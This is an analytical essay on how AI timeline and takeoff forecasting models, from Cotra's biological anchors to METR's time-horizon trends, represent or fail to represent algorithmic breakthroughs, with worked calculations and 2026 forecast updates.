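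The width of the distribution partly accounts for smaller breakthroughs. Cotra gave the lifetime and evolution anchors spreads of about 5 OOMs, based on her beliefs about algorithmic progress. She would also count an anchor as correct if researchers found an unexpected method whose compute requirement fell within its range. Her "2020 methods" include techniques that researchers could design with a few years of effort. But this uncertainty is about how hard the problem was in 2020, and it does not include a chance that someone invents a much better method in 2035.

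Within each anchor, the ceiling also limits how large a later breakthrough could be. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors allow about 2 OOMs of algorithmic gains over the whole century. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain of about 2.5 OOMs. There may have been less room for improvement in 2020 than in 2012, but neither anchor allows a second gain of that size.

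Cotra used her judgement for the rest. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because data, testing or regulation might cause delays. She expected it to underestimate the chance of transformative AI arriving by around 2075, because researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path" by then. She guessed that these errors roughly cancelled out near the median, which she rounded from 2052 to 2050.

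### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 interactive forecast is the same type of model, but it uses a different threshold and replaces many of Cotra's fixed values with ranges. Its threshold comes from the Direct Approach, which uses a scaling law to estimate how much compute it takes to train a language model whose writing passes for a human expert's. A judge needs to read more text to detect a better model, and the threshold is the compute needed before the judge would have to read something like a whole scientific paper.

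That calculation gives a soft upper bound, because someone may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. To allow for this, Epoch AI moves the whole distribution of requirements closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, reducing each requirement's distance from that figure, in OOMs, to five sevenths. A requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. The model therefore represents better methods partly as a lower threshold, which applies from the first year of every run. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few OOMs too high, but only if language models of the current general type remain the dominant approach.

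Three quantities determine algorithmic progress after that. The base rate is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image classifiers, 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. A transfer multiplier adjusts it for the difference between image classifiers and potentially transformative systems. Its values come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, and its median is about 0.66, so the typical rate is close to 0.27 OOM, or 1.8× a year. The staff also supplied a range for the limit on total gains, with a median near 5 OOMs and an 80% interval of roughly 2 to 12. If r is the yearly rate and a is the limit, both in OOMs, the gain by year t is

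A(t) = κ(10^((t − 2022)r), 10^a), where κ(v, l) = l(1 − e^(−v/l))

The function κ leaves the gain almost unchanged while the gain is far below the limit. When steady growth alone would have reached the limit, the actual gain is 63% of the limit, which is only 0.2 OOM lower.

The model gives transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030 and a 91% chance by 2100, with a median of 2029. The difference between this median and Cotra's 2052 can't be attributed to the treatment of algorithms, because the typical rate of algorithmic progress is only modestly faster than hers and the thresholds are very different. Epoch AI's wider ranges allow for a long period of fast progress, which Cotra's best guess excludes, but not for a sudden jump.

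### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, would probably use computation so differently from evolution, brains or current networks that their requirements would not apply to it. It might even include a major component that was not a neural network. A halving time measures how quickly one kind of method comes to need less computation. If AGI came from another kind of method, Yudkowsky argued, the forecaster would be tracking the requirements of the wrong one.

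He compared this to forecasting from electricity use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but AGI did not arrive when computers first had 20 watts available. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI systems reliably improved as they used more of it. He thinks computation is the better measure because AI systems do improve with more of it. The reply supports using compute to forecast existing methods, but it doesn't establish that a new method would need a similar amount.

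Karnofsky's main defence was that Cotra had estimated when one brute-force path would become affordable, without assuming that developers would use current methods. By then, somebody might have taken that path or any cheaper one. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but still finds the method useful as a bound. On this reading, a breakthrough can only bring the date forward, so leaving it out makes the predicted date too late.

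Epoch AI's summary lists new paradigms among the things Cotra ignored, whereas Karnofsky quotes her discussing them at length. Both descriptions are fair, because she discussed new paradigms in the text but left them out of the calculation. She also used the result as a central estimate, which requires the delays she didn't model to offset the shortcuts she didn't model.

The bound holds only if the brute-force path works. Yudkowsky thought it probably did not. He suspected a GPT model scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design, given decades of further innovation, would probably work. Their disagreement is largely about the last row of Cotra's table. Yudkowsky's "probably" implies well over 50%, but for a narrower claim about one architecture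 and current training methods. Cotra's 10% covers every training run up to and beyond the scale of evolution.

Karnofsky also doubted that a new paradigm would be dominant by 2040. He argued that deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade and that the more frequent changes of paradigm before 2012 probably reflected slower progress. The transformer, itself a form of deep learning, was invented during that decade, so his argument is about replacing neural networks or gradient descent, the procedure that trains them. It gives little reason to doubt that deep learning could produce another architecture as important as the transformer.

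A commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought the framework gave far too much weight to enlarging existing models and should represent improvements in how performance scales with compute (changes in slope). Another commenter, answering a different doubt, suggested that sceptics raise the 10% in Cotra's spreadsheet to 25%. As the earlier calculation showed, that only makes the forecast later, so a model that represents new paradigms needs a separate distribution over when they arrive.

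Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates suggests how to include one. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander describes it as a disjunction: AI arrives when deep learning succeeds or when somebody finds a better paradigm, whichever comes first. If C(Y) is the chance that compute suffices by year Y, and B(Y) is the chance that a sufficient new paradigm has arrived, and the two are independent, then

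P(Y) = 1 − (1 − C(Y)) × (1 − B(Y))

With Cotra's 47% for C in 2050 and an arbitrary 30% for B, the result is 63%. Yudkowsky gave no value for B. The closest he comes to a number in *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, is an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Yudkowsky did not mean entirely seriously.

### The forecast after six years

Alexander returned to the forecast in 2026, when dates in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared the inputs of Cotra's model and Davidson's later one with measurements from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year, but it had grown 10.7×. They had expected algorithmic progress to contribute 1.3× a year, and it had contributed 3.0×. In orders of magnitude, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about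 three quarters of the gap between expected and measured annual growth, and faster growth in compute explains the rest. When Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

Alexander attributes the low estimate of algorithmic progress mostly to the use of AlexNet as a benchmark. Matching this 2012 image classifier is an easy task on which researchers had already found the largest efficiency gains, and later work showed that measured progress can vary by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

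Alexander found no paradigm shift of the kind he understood Yudkowsky to predict. The nearest candidate came in 2024, when developers began having models reason at length before answering, and the length of the tasks the models could complete started to grow faster. He did not think this change was large enough to count, and Cotra's model had no variable for it. He concluded that her assumption of smooth, measurable progress had mostly held. He also gave Yudkowsky credit for the disjunction, since AI was on course to arrive well before 2050 through its first branch.

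The record also counts against Yudkowsky's more specific expectation. Leading models have gone far beyond GPT-4 and are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. But developers added long reasoning and other new training methods, so nobody has tested whether the exact recipe he described would have stalled.

Six years without a paradigm shift are weak evidence about how often such shifts occur. At a breakthrough rate of 5% a year, about 74% of six-year periods would pass without one, so the observation favours a rate of zero over a rate of 5% by only 1.4 to 1. It is stronger evidence against a rate of 20%, at which 26% of six-year periods would pass without one.

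The smooth rate that would have corrected the forecast also includes the effect of breakthroughs, since 3× a year is close to Ho and colleagues' average, which includes the transformer. The gap between 1.3× and 3× adds up to about 2.2 orders of magnitude over six years, nearly as much as Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the transformer. A forecaster who had combined Cotra's slow rate with one large jump around 2023 could have reached almost the same total by 2026, though steadier progress fits the yearly record better.

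Alexander thinks that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. That is doubtful, because Cotra also caps total algorithmic progress, and a forecaster would have to raise the cap as well as the rate. Alexander puts the distance from 2020 to AGI at about 12 OOMs, which takes 22 years at 3.6× a year and 12 years at 10.7×. Algorithms would have to supply about 5.6 OOMs in those 12 years, but Cotra caps them at 3 under the medium-horizon anchor and at 5 even under the evolution anchor. In the earlier worked example, raising algorithmic progress to 3× a year uses up the 3 OOMs by 2026 instead of 2040 but leaves the arrival date at 2044.

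Hadshar's comparison supports this. She used forecasts from a 2022 tournament as inputs to Cotra's model. Forecasts from the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, implied that algorithmic progress would halve compute requirements every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra had assumed. The model's median date still moved later, to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow much more slowly. When Hadshar lengthened the halving time to 2.7 years, the results barely changed.

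Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out a related weakness before the look-back. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he argued that the model was overconfident because the halving times for prices and algorithms were "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Cotra did publish conservative, best-guess and aggressive versions, which gave transformative AI a 2%, 18% and 45% chance of arriving by 2036, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. But the best guess did not account for the chance that the aggressive settings were right, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the 2026 consensus.

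To address Hobbhahn's criticism, a model would need to draw the rate from a distribution and also let it change during a run. Epoch AI made the first change in 2023, but the rate in its model still can't change during a run.

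## Takeoff models in which research effort produces algorithmic progress

Takeoff models calculate the rate of algorithmic progress from how much research developers are doing, so the rate can change during a run. It can rise when AI systems take over research work and fall as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

### The research production law

Most of these models use an equation from the economics of growth. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write it as

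dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β), where R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

S is the level of AI software, which here means algorithms, data and every other source of progress except more compute. dS/dt is the speed at which S rises. R is the research input, which combines L, the labour of human or AI researchers, with C, the compute available for experiments. The exponent α sets the relative importance of labour and compute. λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, so that doubling the research input less than doubles the speed of progress. β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves. The constants a, b and c fit the model to the initial growth rate.

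Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which is proportional to R^λ × S^(−β). Davidson and Houlden's central estimates correspond to α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. Suppose algorithms are improving 3× a year (0.48 OOM), and over some period the research workforce doubles, experiment compute quadruples and software doubles. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23, and the extra compute multiplies it by 4^0.3, or 1.52. New ideas are also harder to find once software has doubled, which multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84. The combined factor is 1.57, so algorithms now improve by 0.75 OOM a year, or 5.6×. If software had doubled without any growth in the workforce or compute, the rate would have dropped to 0.40 OOM a year, or 2.5×.

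Once AI does all the research, research labour L rises in proportion to software S. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα − β). With the exponents above, this is 2^0.05, so each doubling arrives about 3% sooner than the one before. Davidson and Houlden call the ratio r = λα/β the returns to software research, and their median for it is 1.2. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

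As long as labour and compute change smoothly, so does S, and the law never produces a jump. A forecaster could add one by hand, but it could slow later progress. Suppose human researchers find an architecture worth 2.5 OOMs, which is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the transformer. S rises 316-fold overnight while L and C stay the same. The growth rate falls to 316^(−0.25), or 24%, of its old value, and algorithms that had been improving 3× a year now improve only 1.3× a year. This happens because, in the law, every gain in S makes further ideas harder to find, whatever its source. A real new architecture might instead open up a fresh set of easy improvements. To keep the old pace, the forecaster would also have to multiply a by about four. After full automation, the jump no longer slows progress, because it also supplies 316 times as much research labour, leaving progress about 33%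 faster than before.

### Davidson's model, its update and GATE

Davidson's 2023 model starts, like Cotra's, from the compute that human-level AI would need. It then divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks, which raises the research input and makes effective compute grow faster. In Davidson's central estimate, going from 1% to 20% automation takes 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another 4. The increase from 20% to 100% is called the effective-compute gap. He based his estimate of the gap on seven considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size.

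With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted full automation in about 2040, or 2043 according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Crox's 2025 update changed two inputs. One was the growth of effective compute, which Crox raised from about 2.5× a year in the model's interactive version to about 12×. (Alexander's account gives somewhat different figures for both.) This change alone moved full automation to late 2034.

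Crox also changed the estimate of the distance left to full automation. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and put them at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. On Davidson's scale, a system at 2.5% has about 5.4 orders of magnitude to go, so full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ in the original model. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and for faster and slower scenarios, and settled on a mean of 2030.

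In the updated model's central run, algorithmic efficiency rises by 6 to 7 OOMs in about two years near full automation, far more than the transformer's 2.5. The rise is smooth, but steep enough that it could be mistaken for a breakthrough on a graph. It starts only when AI is doing most of the research, and earlier growth determines its timing. Human researchers, by contrast, could discover a new architecture in any year, including one in which AI contributes almost nothing.

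To put that discovery into Davidson's model, a forecaster would have to change a setting partway through a run. For a level shift, they would raise S. For a slope change in the return to compute, they would shrink the effective-compute gap, since each OOM would take AI through more of the remaining tasks. For a gate, they would change the requirement from unreachable to finite. Crox's revision cut the requirement by 3.7 OOMs, more than the gain from the transformer, but the cut applied from the first year of the run.

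Epoch AI's GATE model has the same core as Davidson's. According to the AI Futures Project, it sets the compute requirement as Cotra did and uses the same kind of growth law for software, and its median settings give human-level AI in 2034. GATE also tracks how automation affects the wider economy and how those effects feed back into AI development. It would have to represent a breakthrough through the same settings as Davidson's model, but the effects could spread further, since a more automated economy might also pay for more compute. Neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim that their models handle the period after full automation well.

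### The AI Futures Model through 2026

The AI Futures Project built its model with that later period in mind. The model's first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete too. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

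The stages differ mainly in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automating code lets a company run experiments sooner, but compute still limits how many it can run. Better taste makes each experiment more useful. In the fastest runs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research arrive sooner than the last. In December 2025, this happened in 38% of runs with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. In his median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved.

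Taste is the closest these models come to representing the skill of finding new architectures, but the model treats it as a multiplier on the value of the average experiment. An AI with ten times better taste gets ten times as much from its experiments, and no single experiment changes what later ones can achieve. A breakthrough would have to change a setting that stays fixed during a run, such as the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, or the limits of intelligence.

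The developers use their judgement to adjust the model's output for what it leaves out. Lifland raised the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mostly because AI might also automate chip research and production. Kokotajlo widened his distribution in both directions. He also questioned the model's tendency to pair early arrival with fast takeoff. He suggested that takeoff might be extremely fast if AI takes longer to arrive, because a lot of compute will have accumulated and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently. A late breakthrough would tend to produce the same pattern.

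The forecasts changed three times in 2026, and a new architecture caused none of the changes. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates a leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2×, so that AI added 1× to the engineers' normal speed. He expected this addition to double every 5 months and the Automated Coder to arrive at an uplift of 20×, when the addition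 would be 19×. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the developers found somewhat encouraging. But this agreement is weak evidence about breakthroughs, because all three methods extend smooth trends and would miss the same jump. After the judgemental adjustments, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, all assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

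The August version also began to simulate training runs, so better software has its full effect only after a company trains a new model with it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. The delay should apply especially to a new architecture, which developers usually can't add to a network they have already trained. In the same update, the AI Futures Project called it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines capability, but the model still does so. Each OOM of training compute adds a fixed number of points to its capability index.

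The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress 1.7×. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

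In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the 1.7× figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Also requiring a 1.2× speed-up in May made the median later, because it ruled out many of the runs in which the speed-up was growing fastest. This filtering selects the smooth curves that best fit recent events. It cannot select a run in which AI's contribution to research followed the old path until summer and then changed course, because the model doesn't generate any. Lifland and colleagues considered several possible reasons for the miss, including wrong settings and wrong equations, but reached no firm conclusion.

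### METR's simpler model

METR reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. Its version of the research law is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here L is human labour only, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated, and ζ is the return to experiment compute. Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI automates half of the tasks, there is twice as much human labour for each of the rest. AI never automates everything, which is a deliberately conservative assumption. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve:

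f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, and METR draws 1/v from a range of 1.5 to 4.2. Raising it from 50% to 99% takes about 5.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute at the middle of that range, 3.0 at the low end, and 8.4 at the high end.

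The model starts in January 2026, with software improving 5× a year and AI automating between a quarter and a half of research tasks. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In the median run, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. In most runs, software is at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035.

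Each run draws its parameters once and then follows a smooth curve. A level shift would raise S partway through, and an architecture with a better return to compute would raise v. If v rose by a factor of 1.39, the ratio between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's, the 5.7 OOMs between 50% and 99% automation would shrink to 4.1. This is only an illustration, since the 1.39 comes from errors in predicting text and may not carry over to research tasks. But METR's dates are most sensitive to v and β, the difficulty of finding further improvements, and a new architecture could plausibly change both.

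METR mentions architectural breakthroughs only when describing how the forecast could fail. Its note says that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless somebody deliberately slows progress or it "hits a wall". Hitting a wall would mean something like slower growth in compute and labour around 2030, no architectural breakthroughs, and nothing new for developers to usefully spend resources on. Developers have already scaled up initial training, training on human feedback, training for agency and the compute used while answering. METR thinks one or two more such dimensions could keep progress going. The model's smooth curve therefore assumes some new ideas, even though the model has no variable for their arrival.

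### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden begin where METR's model ends, with AI that has fully automated AI research. By this they mean AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but the speed-up is much smaller because parallel work has diminishing returns. An exponent of 0.3 gives a speed-up of about 7.7 (900^0.3), close to their median of 8. They hold compute constant and ask how far software alone could go.

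The model draws four parameters for each run.

| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Return to parallel labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling on efficiency | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |

The value of r is estimated from past progress. In Epoch AI's data on image recognition, each doubling of cumulative research effort came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden adjusted this figure for compute bottlenecks and for gains in capability that efficiency leaves out. Any breakthroughs in the record therefore raise r just as small refinements do. During a run, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance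 to the ceiling. In the median case, progress speeds up for about 2 of the 11 orders of magnitude and then slows down.

Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, will occur within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten or more years' worth. Three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and another three between that and o3, one of the early reasoning models. Since they attribute only half of recent progress to software, three years of total progress would require six years of software progress. The median initial speed-up of 8× would be enough if progress did not slow much during the year. Ten years of total progress would require software to average 20 times its recent pace.

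In one variant, AI takes over research gradually, the median r is higher, and the distance from the ceiling is 3 orders of magnitude greater. Davidson and Houlden say their conclusions hold in both versions, but the chance of ten or more years nearly doubles in the variant, from 17% to 32%. The chance of three or more years barely changes, from 56% to 59%.

They conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, "won't be 30X faster absent a major paradigm shift". The model could not have produced any other result, because it equates each OOM below the ceiling with a year of recent progress. Thirty years of progress would need 30 OOMs, and even the most favourable run has room for only 16. The ceiling is also the parameter they are least sure of. They estimated it from how much more efficiently people learn than a fully automated AI researcher would, and how far human learning is from the best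 possible, which they admit involved a lot of guesswork. The ceiling also limits the ten-year result, because in 40% of runs it is less than 10 OOMs away, and ten years of progress cannot occur however high r is.

The first limitation Davidson and Houlden list is that their model assumes smooth trends. Superhuman AI might unlock a radically new paradigm, or the current one might stop producing gains soon after AI automates research. The model leaves out both possibilities, which makes its distribution's tails too thin at both ends. The 60% and 20% are therefore estimates for a world in which no paradigm shift occurs and the current paradigm doesn't run out early.

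### Large in the old units, small in the new

Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress in one year is more likely to come from a paradigm shift that works "without significant increases in effective compute" than from a gain of 30 orders of magnitude in effective compute. A reader of the paper's forum version found this confusing, because effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would need to do as well, so any gain in capability raises it by definition. The reader suggested that Davidson and Houlden might have meant that no amount of compute would have been enough under the old paradigm.

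Davidson replied that the answer depends on which paradigm is used to measure progress. He imagined a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capability as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. Progress would be enormous by the old paradigm's measure, but algorithms might have improved by only a couple of orders of magnitude by the new one's.

His example is an extreme slope change. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so each OOM in the new paradigm is worth about ten in the old. The corresponding ratio for the move from LSTMs to transformers was 1.39. With a ratio of ten, thirty years of progress, or 30 OOMs in old units, would take 3 OOMs in new ones. Davidson and Houlden's highest ceiling, 16 OOMs, would be 1.6 OOMs away, a factor of 40.

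It therefore matters whether the ceiling applies to the old units or the new. If it limits how capable AI can become with a given amount of compute, it also applies to a new paradigm, which would only reach it sooner. If it limits how much researchers can improve the current kind of system, a new paradigm would have its own ceiling. Davidson and Houlden intend the first meaning, since their estimate allows for learning algorithms better than the brain's. But they measure the distance to the ceiling in units that come from recent systems, and a new paradigm would change those units.

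The reader's suggestion describes a gate, which changing the units does not help represent. A gate could appear in these models only as a change in what AI can do at a given level of effective compute, and the models fix what AI can do at each level before a run begins.

### Would automated researchers find the breakthroughs?

Kokotajlo has replied to the complaint that such models ignore new paradigms. He finds it especially plausible that current systems have two weaknesses: they don't keep learning from experience after training, and they need far more data than people do. But he is not sure that AI must overcome either weakness to automate AI research. Much larger versions of current systems might be enough, and once they accelerate research, he expects the paradigm shifts that would fix these weaknesses "to happen soon after". On this view, a takeoff model needs no separate term for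 breakthroughs, because the automated researchers in its later stages would find them.

Events in 2026 offer some support for his premise. If METR's estimate is right, AI was already speeding up progress considerably without a new architecture. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts how much of the speedup was due to AI and thinks more compute for experiments was probably an important cause. Halstead's August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. The tasks had answers that the testers could verify, so success on them is only indirect evidence that AI could recognise a new architecture whose advantage becomes clear in much larger training runs.

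How soon a breakthrough would come depends on how much software progress speeds up. Suppose that the chance of a breakthrough is 5% a year when humans do the research, and that the rate rises in proportion to the speed of software progress. With Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of 8×, the chance in the first year would be about 34%, and half of all runs would still have had no breakthrough after 1.7 years. The first-year chance would be 81% with a speed-up of 32× and 10% with one of 2×. At the median speed-up, a takeoff lasting several years would probably include a breakthrough, while one lasting a few months probably would not unless research sped up much further along the way. The 5% is arbitrary, and the rate may rise less than proportionally. If finding a new architecture depends mainly on large experiments, 900 times as much labour with the same compute might hardly raise the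 rate.

In these models, extra effort from automated researchers makes S rise faster, according to the historical relationship between effort and efficiency. If the historical record contains breakthroughs as large as the ones automated researchers find, that relationship accounts for them on average. But the models keep the return to compute, the ceiling and any gates as they were set at the start of the run, even if a discovery would change them. Kokotajlo's argument therefore gives a reason to expect breakthroughs during takeoff, but doesn't give the models a way to represent them.

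Tadepalli also questions the later step from superhuman AI research to expert ability in every field. People who expect a long wait often argue that this step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in those fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible and points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. If the step requires data that somebody has to gather from the world, a thousandfold increase in research labour might not produce it quickly.

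Kokotajlo's reply also depends on the order of events. If human researchers find a new architecture before AI automates much of their work, the Automated Coder could arrive earlier than in any of the smooth runs with the same starting settings. If automating research itself requires continual learning or much better use of data, human researchers must make that discovery before automated researchers can exist. The wait would then depend on how often human researchers, with whatever help current AI can give, find breakthroughs of that size.

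## Extrapolated capability trends, where a breakthrough is a change of slope

Some forecasters plot what AI systems can do against their release dates and extend the line until it reaches the ability in question, without modelling compute or research effort. The method involves little theory, and more elaborate models also draw on it. The AI Futures Project, for instance, uses such a line to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

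### From test scores to a date

The best-known line of this kind shows METR's time horizon. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve:

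chance of success = σ(k × (ln H − ln t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, H is the agent's time horizon, k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points put k at about 0.8, which implies a 26% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

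METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite METR's original finding that the horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. To get a date, a forecaster picks a threshold and counts the doublings needed to reach it. Suppose the best models reach 40 hours in late 2026 and the threshold is a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 5.6 doublings away. The trend reaches that threshold in early 2030 if each doubling takes 7 months, or in mid-2028 if each takes 3.6 months.

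The threshold is a guess. Kokotajlo asks whether automating a company's coding would require a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability or a hundred-year one. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years even at 4 months per doubling.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tests. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses all the available scores together to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability* likens the index to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160.

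Neither line has a term for algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues write the growth of the horizon as

growth of H = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where γ is the return to effective compute and growth is in OOMs a year. A forecaster who extends the line needs only the left-hand side. Any breakthrough during the period of the data has already raised the slope, and extending the line assumes that new ones will keep arriving at the same pace.

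However, METR's series starts in 2019, two years after the transformer was introduced, so the transformer affects the line only through γ. Extending the line assumes that the kinds of developments seen since 2019 will continue, and those don't include a new architecture as important as the transformer.

### The bend of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to work through a problem at length before answering. They were still transformers, so they don't count as an architectural breakthrough. But this change of method has had a more visible effect on these series than any other since 2019, so it is the best available test of how accurate an extrapolated trend remains after a change of method.

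The table shows the change in each series. The first and third rows come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the second from a later Epoch AI analysis with data up to September 2026, the fourth from *METR Time Horizons*, and the last from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

| Series | Before | After | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, one line with a bend | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | April 2024 |
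| ECI, separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 |
| METR horizon, one line with a bend | not stated | 40% faster | October 2024 |
| METR horizon, newer task suite | about 3.3× a year | about 10× a year | 2024 |
| WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems | no change found | no change found | none |

The separate ECI lines divide the shift into a jump and a change of slope. When the o1 models came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. Two years later, the gap between the extended lines would be about 20 points, and the steeper slope would account for more than 15 of them.

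Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a 10× increase in pretraining compute, or one OOM, compared with Gundlach and colleagues' 2.5 for the transformer. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of γ (0.454), a tenfold gain makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer. At one doubling every 7 months, that is about 10 or 11 months of progress, close to the nine months from the ECI. If the move had only raised the level of the trend, a forecaster who ignored it would have been wrong by less than a year. Most of its effect on forecasts depends on whether it also caused the steeper slope.

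The timing seems to count against that. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that the faster trend appears to start around February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and that several models without built-in reasoning fit it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the ECI bend also ends in August 2024, just before the o1 models came out.

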